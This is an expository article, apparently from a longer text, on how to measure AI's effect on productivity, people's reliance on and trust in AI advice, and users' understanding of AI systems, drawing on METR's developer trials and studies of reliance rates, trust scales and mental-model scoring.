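For METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their large software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They recorded how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Because they had described the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive with AI just by splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing longer code. Studies that count lines of code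 or completed changes don't have this protection.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%. The developers also reported the measured times themselves, so their mistake was in judging how long the same work would have taken without AI.

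The 19% slowdown applies to AI tools from the first half of 2025, when the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and it is no longer the current effect. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the second trial had given an unreliable signal.

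The raw results point to a modest speed-up. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, because of three problems that randomisation could not fix.

More developers refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the refusals. Those who refused were likely the ones who expected the most from AI, and the trial could not measure its effect on them.

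Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that AI shortens from 2 hours to 1.8, and two that it shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving will be 10%. The coin flip makes the tasks assigned to AI comparable with those assigned to be done without it, but neither group is representative of the developer's work. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, which made the two groups less comparable.

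The third problem is that the time spent on a task became ambiguous. A developer can set an AI agent to work on one task and do another while waiting. If both tasks run side by side and finish after two hours, the developer might record two hours for each. If each task would also take two hours without AI, a trial that compares time per task will show no saving, although the developer has done twice as much work in the same time.

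In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for the worry about missing tasks. The speed-up was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If AI does save more time on tasks where developers expect larger savings, leaving out those tasks will bias the measured speed-up downwards.

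METR considered several new designs, including one that would assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but it would give enthusiasts even more reason to refuse. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published on 30 November 2026, instead gave everyone AI and the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids refusals and hidden tasks, but it measures the advantage of one AI over another on a single task, so it can't show how much faster people work with either AI than without one.

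### Time saved and value gained

Even a perfect measure of time would not show how much more people achieve, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a code change. Before AI, the engineer produces four of each a day. When AI halves the time a code change takes, the engineer still produces four documents but now produces eight code changes.

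The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so productivity on the old tasks is up by 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so productivity on the new tasks is up by 50%. The gain in value normally lies between the two, depending on how useful the extra code is. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The measures differ more as AI gets faster. If the time per code change falls from five hours to one, productivity rises by 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while value rises by 124%. Placing the gain in value between the two productivity figures assumes that people know how much AI helps on each task and choose their work sensibly, which METR's own first trial gives some reason to doubt.

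This helps explain why other kinds of data have given much larger numbers than the trials. METR had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because people use the agent where they expect it to help, and some of the work wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. The transcripts also leave out time spent in meetings, and someone who is four times faster for half the day and no faster for the other half is only 2.5 times as productive overall. When METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates, they were typically off by a factor of two or three. The staff member with the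 highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, which suggests that parallel work is a large part of what the trials missed.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents evidently distinguished speed from value, but neither figure is necessarily accurate. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and it concluded that both were overstating them. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. As a rough measure of willingness to adopt AI, respondents also said how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, but METR considers this weak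 evidence because the answers varied so widely.

Counting output can overstate how much AI helps. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates the effect on research output. If coding took up a share $\beta$ of researchers' time and code output rises by a factor of $M$, then under a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of $M^{\beta}$. If they spent half their time coding, that is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. Kwa's best guess is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may produce code they barely need. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to about two.

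When developers each write more code, their firm may not produce much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as it took longer and more of the code needed revision. An evaluator who timed only the developers writing the code would have missed this extra work, which fell on their colleagues.

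Measuring the whole organisation's output avoids that mistake, but makes it hard to find a comparison. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without AI, so it had to argue against other explanations, such as faster growth in computing power. Outsiders can check only part of that argument because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted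 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

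## Measuring how they work together

To find out how people and an AI reached a result, an evaluator needs a record of their work. The usual sources are logs of what users open and type, recordings of them at work, coded transcripts of their dialogue with the AI, and their answers before and after seeing the AI's advice.

### What each record shows

Logs show whether people check an AI's claims. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could click to open. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% in the group without an explanation and 55% and 57% in the groups with one, so the explanations probably replaced some checking. Logs can't show whether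 people read the documents they open.

Recordings can reveal problems the evaluator didn't think to look for. Before the main experiment, Warren and colleagues recorded five people thinking aloud. The first three had to judge whether each claim was true, and the researchers noticed that they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research" and added a five-minute limit, and the last two people paid more attention to the AI. Each session took about an hour, so recordings rarely cover many users.

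Researchers code a dialogue by labelling what each message does, such as asking a question or correcting a misunderstanding, and then counting the labels. This method suits long conversations with a language model, where there may be no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. The labels are judgements, so two people should label some of the same messages independently to see how often they agree.

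Comparing users' answers before and after they see the AI's advice gives the most direct evidence of what the advice changed. If a user's final answer matches the AI's, the user may have followed the advice or may have already had the same answer. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they know the user's first answer.

### Four rates of reliance

Suppose a user judges whether each of 100 loan applicants is creditworthy, sees an AI's advice on each and can then change the answer. The user never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

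| User's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Holds firm in 9, switches in 3 |
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer |

The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's, here (24 + 3 + 50 + 8) / 100 = 0.85. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements between the user and the AI in which the user switched to the AI's answer, here 27 / 42, or about 0.64. Neither fraction depends on who was right.

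Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2023 that do:

$$\text{relative positive AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right}} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80$$

$$\text{relative positive self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong}} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$$

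The user ends with 50 + 24 + 9 = 83 right answers, three more than the AI alone. A second user might start with the same answers and also switch in 27 of the 42 disagreements, chosen at random. The agreement and switch fractions would be the same, but relative positive AI reliance would fall to 0.64 and relative positive self-reliance to 0.36, and the second user would get only about 74 right.

The last two rates need to be read together because a user who always switches scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while a user who never switches scores the reverse.

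Measures of reliance can show effects that accuracy misses. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications, before and after advice from an AI that was right on seven. One group saw only the advice, while the others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant differences, but reliance varied a great deal. Relative positive AI reliance was 0.35 without explanations and between 0.48 and 0.60 with them, though only the highest figure, for a simple scripted chatbot, was significantly above 0.35. Relative positive self-reliance was 0.57 without explanations, between 0.23 and 0.29 with the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots, and 0.11 with a chatbot that ran on a language model. An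 evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the explanations did very little, and missed that people who had them gave up far more of their own right answers.

### What the rates miss

Both of Schemmer's rates leave out every case where the user and the AI initially agreed. In the example above, that includes eight cases where both were wrong. An explanation with an obvious flaw might lead the user to notice some of those shared errors, but neither rate would change as a result. When a task has more than two possible answers, the rates also leave out cases where the user and the AI give different wrong answers.

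The denominators can be very small. Nine out of 12 is consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 95%. In the loan experiment, the AI was wrong on three of ten applications, so each participant's self-reliance score was based on at most three decisions. One person's score therefore means little, though averages over 60 people are more stable.

Using these rates also means judging decisions by information that the user didn't have. In the worked example, the AI was right in 30 of the 42 disagreements. A user who couldn't tell the good advice from the bad would do best to switch every time, which would give 80 right answers and a self-reliance score of zero. The score is accurate, since the user caught no errors, but calling the user's policy careless would be unfair.

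Asking for a first answer may also change how people use the advice. Someone who has already worked through a case has more to compare the advice with, and perhaps a reason to defend their answer. Researchers sometimes ask for a first answer to make people think before they accept an AI's output, which Warren and colleagues describe as a form of "cognitive forcing". According to He and colleagues, such techniques can reduce over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 of them asked participants for a first answer. Much of the published evidence may therefore describe people who were more careful than users who see the advice straight away.

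This matters less if the real job also requires a first answer, as when a clinician has to record a reading before opening the AI's. Otherwise, an evaluator can ask a random half of the participants for a first answer and compare the two halves' final answers. In the ultrasound study, clinicians instead gave their unaided estimates at least a day before the aided ones. That probably weakens the effect, but a clinician's estimate for the same image may change between days, and that change would be included in the weight of advice as if it were a response to the AI.

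### One name for several measures

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying reliance in their 22 studies, and the same behaviour can get a different label under each. Ten studies used only the AI's advice and the final answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten took Schemmer's "appropriateness" view, which also uses the first answer and counts only cases where either that answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The other two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

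| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The numbers differ as well as the labels, so two papers could report over-reliance of 55% and 7% for the same behavior. In the loan example, the AI was wrong 20 times and the user ended up with its wrong answer in 11 of those cases, which is 55% over-reliance on the traditional view. Excluding the eight cases where the user had already made the same error gives 3 out of 12, or 25%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those three cases by all 42 disagreements, which gives 7%.

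The best figure depends on the purpose. The 55% is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's errors reach patients, while the 25% is useful to a designer who wants to know how often the AI's advice leads people to abandon right answers. Both need the underlying counts to compare their results with anyone else's, so a report should include the full table of first answers, advice and final answers.

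All of these measures assume that each case has a right answer and that the user either takes the advice or doesn't. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study could choose to do more research, which counts as not using the AI even if they thought its advice was probably right. Raees and Papangelis note that there is often no fixed right answer against which to score generative AI, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

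### Trust ratings and behaviour

Trust and reliance don't always go together. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), earlier research shows that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. Conversely, someone who trusts an AI may still check its work because the stakes are high.

Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale for explainable AI has eight statements, and users rate how much they agree with each on a five-point scale. The statements cover whether users feel confident in the tool, find its outputs predictable, can count on it to be correct, feel safe relying on it, find it quick, are wary of it, think it does better than a novice, and like using it to make decisions. The evaluator reverses the score for wariness.

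These are different matters, and a user could find a tool quick and predictable without relying on it for anything important. A high score isn't always good, either. In the statement about correctness, users rate whether the tool is right "all the time", and a well-informed user of any fallible AI should disagree. The evaluator therefore has to compare the ratings with the AI's actual reliability.

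Much of the evidence that explanations build trust is about attitudes. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. This is reasonable evidence that people feel better about systems that give explanations. It provides little evidence on whether they follow the advice more, and even less on whether they follow only the good advice.

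Warren and colleagues measured both behaviour and trust, using a trust questionnaire that participants filled in after the fact-checking task. The questionnaire was adapted from research on consumers' trust in websites. Across all 208 people, the correlation between trust and how often they used the AI's prediction was 0.425, so differences in trust account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). If both measures follow bell curves, about 64% of people with above-average trust would also use the AI's prediction more often than average, compared with 50% if trust and behaviour were unrelated.

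Even this moderate figure may be unreliable. Warren and colleagues also report the correlation within each of their three groups, and all three are negative: −0.35 with explanations of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 with explanations of its verdict and −0.35 with neither. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ widely in both trust and reliance, and the experiment found no significant difference between them in either, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The positive correlation fits the participants' comments better, such as "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

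Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), reprints the experiment with both sets of figures unchanged. But it calls the questionnaire measure "subjective reliance", where the original article calls it trust. A reader of both versions could easily mistake them for separate findings about different things.

Even if the 0.425 figure is right, it doesn't show that trust causes reliance. Participants rated their trust at the end, so following the AI may have led them to report more trust. The measure of behaviour also combines good and bad reliance. Participants used the AI's prediction for 73% of the claims it got right and 36% of those it got wrong.

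### Following right advice and recovering from wrong advice

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated those two kinds of case in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They ran three experiments with university science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then to 3.81. The explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Students were also less likely to change a first answer if they were more confident in it. When the AI disagreed,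 they adopted its answer 82% of the time if their confidence was at its lowest and 36% if it was at its highest.

The other two experiments compared forms of support between groups of 20 students. One used ten of the visual puzzles, and the other used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six of the ten items. Cohen and colleagues measured agreement, which is how often students chose the AI's answer when it was right, and recovery, which is how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Students' accuracy is therefore 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery.

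| Task and support | Agreement with right advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy | Ratings: understanding, clarity, trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 4.10, 3.50, 3.95 |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.21, 4.42, 4.54 |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | Averages not reported |
| LSAT: language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40, 4.40, 4.45 |
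| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85, 3.70, 3.80 |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26, 3.74, 4.00 |

On the puzzles, students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of those four groups saw written explanations, one saw probabilities, one saw only the AI's answer, and one saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. Their scores did not differ significantly. The differences in recovery across the groups also narrowly missed significance, although the gap between written explanations and probabilities looks large. A language model produced the explained answers and a specialised image model produced the probabilities, so the two models' errors may not have been equally easy to spot.

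A recovery rate needs a baseline too. The 16.2% is lower than the 24.6% that unaided students scored on the whole test, which suggests that the explanations may have led some students to miss answers they would otherwise have found. To confirm this, the evaluator would need the unaided students' score on the four puzzles that the AI got wrong.

On the LSAT questions, students who saw the language model's explanations did best on every measure. They were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%, and they were better at following its right answers and catching its wrong ones, though they still missed more than half of its errors. Their advantage in accuracy was clear. It is less clear whether their advantage in catching errors was statistically significant, because the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for both, which looks like a copying error.

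Ratings only partly matched performance. On the LSAT questions, the group that performed best also gave the highest ratings. But students who saw probabilities reported slightly more trust than those who saw expert explanations (4.00 against 3.80, not a significant difference), even though their accuracy was 8.5 points lower. The language model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so these students may have had good reason to feel confident and no way to tell when the model was wrong.

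### The effort behind a good result

Someone planning a trip with a language model has no first answer to compare with the final one, and the plan may take an hour of corrections. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measures how much interaction people needed to reach a result of a given quality.

They used sessions from four tasks. Three came from Collaborative Gym, a platform on which people work with an AI agent in a shared workspace: planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The main analysis used the 184 of these sessions that produced a finished piece of work. For the fourth, 42 university students worked with GPT-5.1 to form a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations, test it and present the result as a chart. (The sample sizes don't quite add up, as part of the dialogue analysis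 cites 233 sessions.)

A language model scored each finished product from 1 to 5 against a written list of criteria. Two of the researchers scored some of the work themselves, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 for the Collaborative Gym tasks and 0.74 for the charts. The measure of cost was

$$\text{cost} = \text{user's tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{AI's tokens}$$

where tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. The AI's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. A user who writes 400 tokens and receives 2,000 has a cost of 1,400.

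Sessions that produced travel plans in the top quality band used anywhere from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70.6-fold difference. An evaluation that scored only the plans would have rated the sessions at both extremes as equally successful.

The relation between session length and quality depended on the task. Longer sessions tended to produce better related-work sections (a correlation of +0.55) and, less strongly, better travel plans (+0.27). Length had almost no relation to quality for data analysis (−0.13), and longer sessions tended to produce worse charts (−0.48). A related-work section may well improve with each round of additions, while a long session on a chart may mean that the code kept failing. Rewarding short sessions would therefore penalise some of the best related-work sections, but rewarding long ones would favour people who were stuck.

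Imai and colleagues then checked whether users' ratings reflected the cost. If they did, users should give lower ratings to more expensive sessions of the same quality, so cost and ratings should be negatively correlated.

| Rating | Tasks | Sessions | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome quality | Collaborative Gym | 155 | −0.04 |
| Communication | Collaborative Gym | 41 | −0.14 |
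| Satisfaction | Collaborative Gym | 184 | −0.24 |
| Speed | Charts | 42 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | Charts | 42 | +0.13 |
| Confidence | Charts | 42 | +0.41 |

Only satisfaction fell reliably as effort rose. Confidence rose with effort, perhaps because people who had put more work into a chart felt surer of it. An evaluator who asked about satisfaction could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked about confidence. The other four correlations could be due to chance, though with about 40 sessions a real but modest relation would be hard to detect. All six ratings correlated at most weakly with the scored quality of the work, the highest correlation being 0.14. The users' ratings and the model's scores evidently measured different things, and it isn't clear that the model's scores were always the better measure.

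To see what raised the cost of sessions, Imai and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label every message and compared the top and bottom quarters of sessions, ranked by a formula that subtracts cost from quality. Messages that slowed the conversation down, for example by questioning an assumption, were about equally frequent in both, but the AI sent more of them in the top quarter and users sent more in the bottom quarter. In the top quarter, 44% of the AI's turns contained a question to clarify or redirect the task, compared with 27% in the bottom quarter. Users in the bottom quarter corrected misunderstandings 0.83 times per session, compared with 0.22 in the top quarter, and asked for or gave clarification 0.63 times, compared with 0.27.

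Imai and colleagues conclude that an AI should ask its questions early, before misunderstandings build up. This is plausible, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI asked an average of 1.81 questions per session in both the top- and bottom-ranked sessions. Its questions made up a larger share of the top sessions because those sessions had about half as many turns, and the ranking itself penalizes longer sessions. The difference in users' corrections is stronger evidence, because they were nearly four times as frequent in the bottom quarter, which is more than the extra length alone would explain.

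The dialogue findings are also correlational. A clear request may lead to useful questions from the AI and a quick finish, while a vague or difficult one may need many corrections whatever the AI does. To test whether early questions help, researchers would have to randomly assign some users to an AI that asks questions early, as Imai and colleagues recommend.

Token counts measure effort only roughly. A user can paste in a thousand tokens in a second, skim a long reply, or spend ten minutes checking one number in a short one. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture attention, frustration or the work of judging whether an answer is correct. Their productivity rankings stayed broadly similar when they counted turns or only the user's tokens, but those counts don't capture these things either. A user who accepts the first travel plan without reading it would use very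 few tokens and so appear efficient.

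## Measuring what users understand

Logs and reliance rates show what users did with an AI's advice, but not what they believe about the AI. Two people who accept the same advice may expect different things from the AI on the next case. An evaluator has to question or test users to learn what they expect, and can easily measure something else by mistake, such as whether they liked the AI's explanation.

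### Good explanations, satisfied users and tested understanding

The quality of an explanation, users' satisfaction with it and their understanding of the AI each need a separate measure. A sonographer might find a clear, accurate heatmap satisfying and still conclude that the AI measures the skull, when it actually compares the image with stored ones.

The goodness checklist in *Measures for explainable AI* has seven items, including whether an explanation is detailed enough, helps a person use the tool and shows how reliable the tool is. Before users spend time on an explanation, outside researchers can use the checklist to check whether it indicates how often the AI is wrong. But one item is whether the explanation helps "me" understand the tool, and a researcher who already understands such tools is a poor judge of whether it would help a nurse.

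*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) offers a different scale, with seven levels for how well an explanation helps users work out for themselves how the AI works. Level 1 shows users which features the AI used, as in a heatmap. Level 2 adds cases it got right, Level 3 cases it got wrong, Level 4 its reasoning and Level 5 a diagnosis of its failures. A system's score is the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. The explanations in the ultrasound study would probably score no higher than Level 2. Seeing failures can help users reject a wrong theory of how the AI works, while seeing only successes may lead them to trust it too much. Hoffman and colleagues applied the scale to recent publications and found that many systems still gave low-level explanations. Even a high score describes only what an explanation offers, and users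 may learn much less from it.

Users rate seven statements on the satisfaction scale, including that they know how the tool works, that the explanation has enough detail and that it is useful for their goals. Hoffman's team define satisfaction as how far users *feel* that they understand the AI, and acknowledge that a satisfied user's understanding may be patchy or wrong. Designers therefore have good reason to revise an explanation that gets low ratings, but they can't conclude from high ratings that users learned anything true.

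A third questionnaire measures curiosity. Each time users ask for an explanation, they tick their reasons from a list of six, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or having been surprised by what it did. Designers can use the answers to decide what to explain. Evaluators can also use them to start an interview, for example by asking a surprised user what they had expected. A lack of requests is harder to interpret, because users may already understand the AI or may not care how it works. An explanation can also suppress curiosity by overwhelming people with detail.

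### Ways to draw out a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so the evaluator has to infer it from what users say, draw or predict. The table shows six of the methods that *Measures for explainable AI* reviews.

| Method | What the user does | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks while doing the task | Gives rich detail about reasoning as it happens | The recordings take a long time to transcribe and analyse |
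| Guided retrospection | Answers questions after the task, perhaps while watching a replay | The evaluator can ask about particular moments without interrupting the work | People overestimate how well they understand |
| Prediction with reasons | Says what the AI will do in a new case, why, and with what confidence | Gives a quick result that the evaluator can check | The result depends heavily on which cases the evaluator chooses |
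| Diagramming | Draws the parts of the system and the links between them | Can show the whole mental model, including causes | Drawing takes time |
| Finding faults | Looks for errors in an explanation | Can expose oversimplified ideas | People may explain the errors away |
| Comparison with an expert | Lists what is right and wrong with an explanation, then sees an expert's list | Avoids long transcripts | May reveal only part of the mental model |

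People explain away errors with what psychologists call knowledge shields, arguments that let them keep a simple but misleading idea. For example, a user who believes an AI never misses a large tumour might blame a miss on a bad scan.

Evaluators can combine several of these methods in one session. In a series of studies by Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and others, people watched a replay of two software agents competing in a strategy game. The researchers paused the replay every few decisions and asked people to predict an agent's next move. After showing the move, they asked people to describe it and explain why the agent had made it.

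Users' reasons for their predictions matter because a wrong prediction alone doesn't show what they have misunderstood. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, distinguish three faults in a mental model: it can lack a relevant element, include an irrelevant one or connect elements wrongly. They imagine an AI that diagnoses diabetes and considers the time of day, because meals affect blood sugar. One user might not know that the AI considers the time, while another might know but think it treats a high reading just after lunch as stronger evidence of diabetes. Both would mispredict the same cases, but they need different explanations. If users only list the factors they think the AI considers, an evaluator can find missing and irrelevant ones, but to find wrong connections, the evaluator also has to ask users what they think affects what.

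### Scoring an account of cruise control

To compare users, an evaluator has to turn what they say into numbers. *Measures for explainable AI* illustrates this with an expert's account of cruise control. A control unit senses the rotation of the drive shaft from a magnet mounted on the shaft and uses this to calculate the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The system adjusts the engine speed until disengaged.

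Hoffman's team counts ten concepts in this account (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as that the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft). A user who mentions four concepts and states two propositions covers 40% of the concepts and 33% of the propositions.

Coverage measures how complete a user's account is, and a user can add false statements without lowering it. Suppose two drivers each state the same two of the expert's propositions. One stops there. The other adds that the system brakes for the car in front and switches itself off in heavy rain, neither of which is true of this car. Both cover 33% of the propositions, but everything the first driver said is correct and only half of what the second said is. The second driver is also much more likely to crash. An evaluator therefore needs at least two figures:

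$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{expert's propositions that the user states}}{\text{all the expert's propositions}} \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{\text{user's true propositions}}{\text{all the user's propositions}}$$

Neither figure reflects how important each proposition is. It is far more important for a driver to know that the system keeps running until it is disengaged than to know that a magnet is involved, so the evaluator might give some propositions more weight.

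Scoring also requires judgement. In the published example, a participant objects that cruise control does not detect the engine speed. The expert claims only that the system detects the rotation of the drive shaft and adjusts the engine speed. A scorer could treat the objection as a misreading or as a correct point about the car, so it is worth having two people score the accounts independently.

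The expert's account also has to match the system. Many newer cars have no mechanical accelerator linkage. If the expert's account includes one, a driver who described such a car correctly would lose marks, and a driver who repeated the account would score 100%.

The problem is worse with AI because, as Schrills and Franke point out, researchers may be unable to extract an AI's real workings or present them clearly. They propose building a mock AI with known rules and asking people to reconstruct the rules by picking conditions from a list. The evaluator then knows the correct answers, but people may understand a handful of fixed rules much better than a real AI. With a real AI, an evaluator can at least test individual claims against its behaviour. If an expert says that the diabetes AI considers the time of day, the evaluator can change only the time and see whether the diagnosis changes.

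### Scoring predictions

Predictions are easier to score because the evaluator can compare them with what the AI does. But marking them right or wrong discards a lot of information when the AI has many options. If almost everyone gets the easy predictions right and almost nobody gets the hard ones right, the scores can't show which explanation works better.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, used a graded score instead. They had 69 people make 17 predictions about the moves of an AI playing three games of an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. The AI gave each square a score, its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, and the researchers calculated

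$$\text{prediction error} = |\text{score of the AI's move} - \text{score of the predicted move}|$$

Suppose the AI plays a square it scores at 40. A user who predicts a square it scores at 38 has an error of 2, and a user who predicts one it scores at −10 has an error of 50. Marking predictions only as right or wrong would treat the two as equally bad.

Half the participants saw the AI's original explanations, and the other half saw a version redesigned to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. The groups differed visibly on one prediction when answers were marked right or wrong, and on six when answers were given a graded score. Hamid and colleagues traced these differences to the redesigned version's list of the five best options the AI had considered for its latest move. Over a third of the people who saw the list commented that it was useful. On three of the six predictions, the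 game was still on much the same course, so an option from the list was usually a good guess. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list wrongly chose from it significantly more often than people who hadn't.

The list was popular and sometimes improved predictions, probably because it gave people a shortcut rather than a better idea of how the AI chose its moves. The researchers could detect this only from predictions made after the game had changed. The finding of six differences against one is less firm, because the researchers identified the differences by looking at plots. The method also works only for an AI that scores all its options.

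### Good control, poor answers

Two reasonable tests of understanding can rank the same people differently, as diagrams and predictions did in the St-Cyr and Burns (2002) experiment mentioned earlier. One possible reason is that a person can draw the parts of a system correctly without being able to predict what those parts will do next. However, *Measures for explainable AI* cites other studies in which different methods gave similar results.

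How well people use a system can also differ from how well they understand it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments in which people controlled simple computer simulations. Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Spoken or written instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk while they worked.

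One of the simulations was a sugar factory, in which people chose how many workers to employ and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. With output $P$ in thousands of tons and workers $W$ in hundreds, the rule was

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

with output limited to between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. If the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the user employs 800 workers, it will make 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons.

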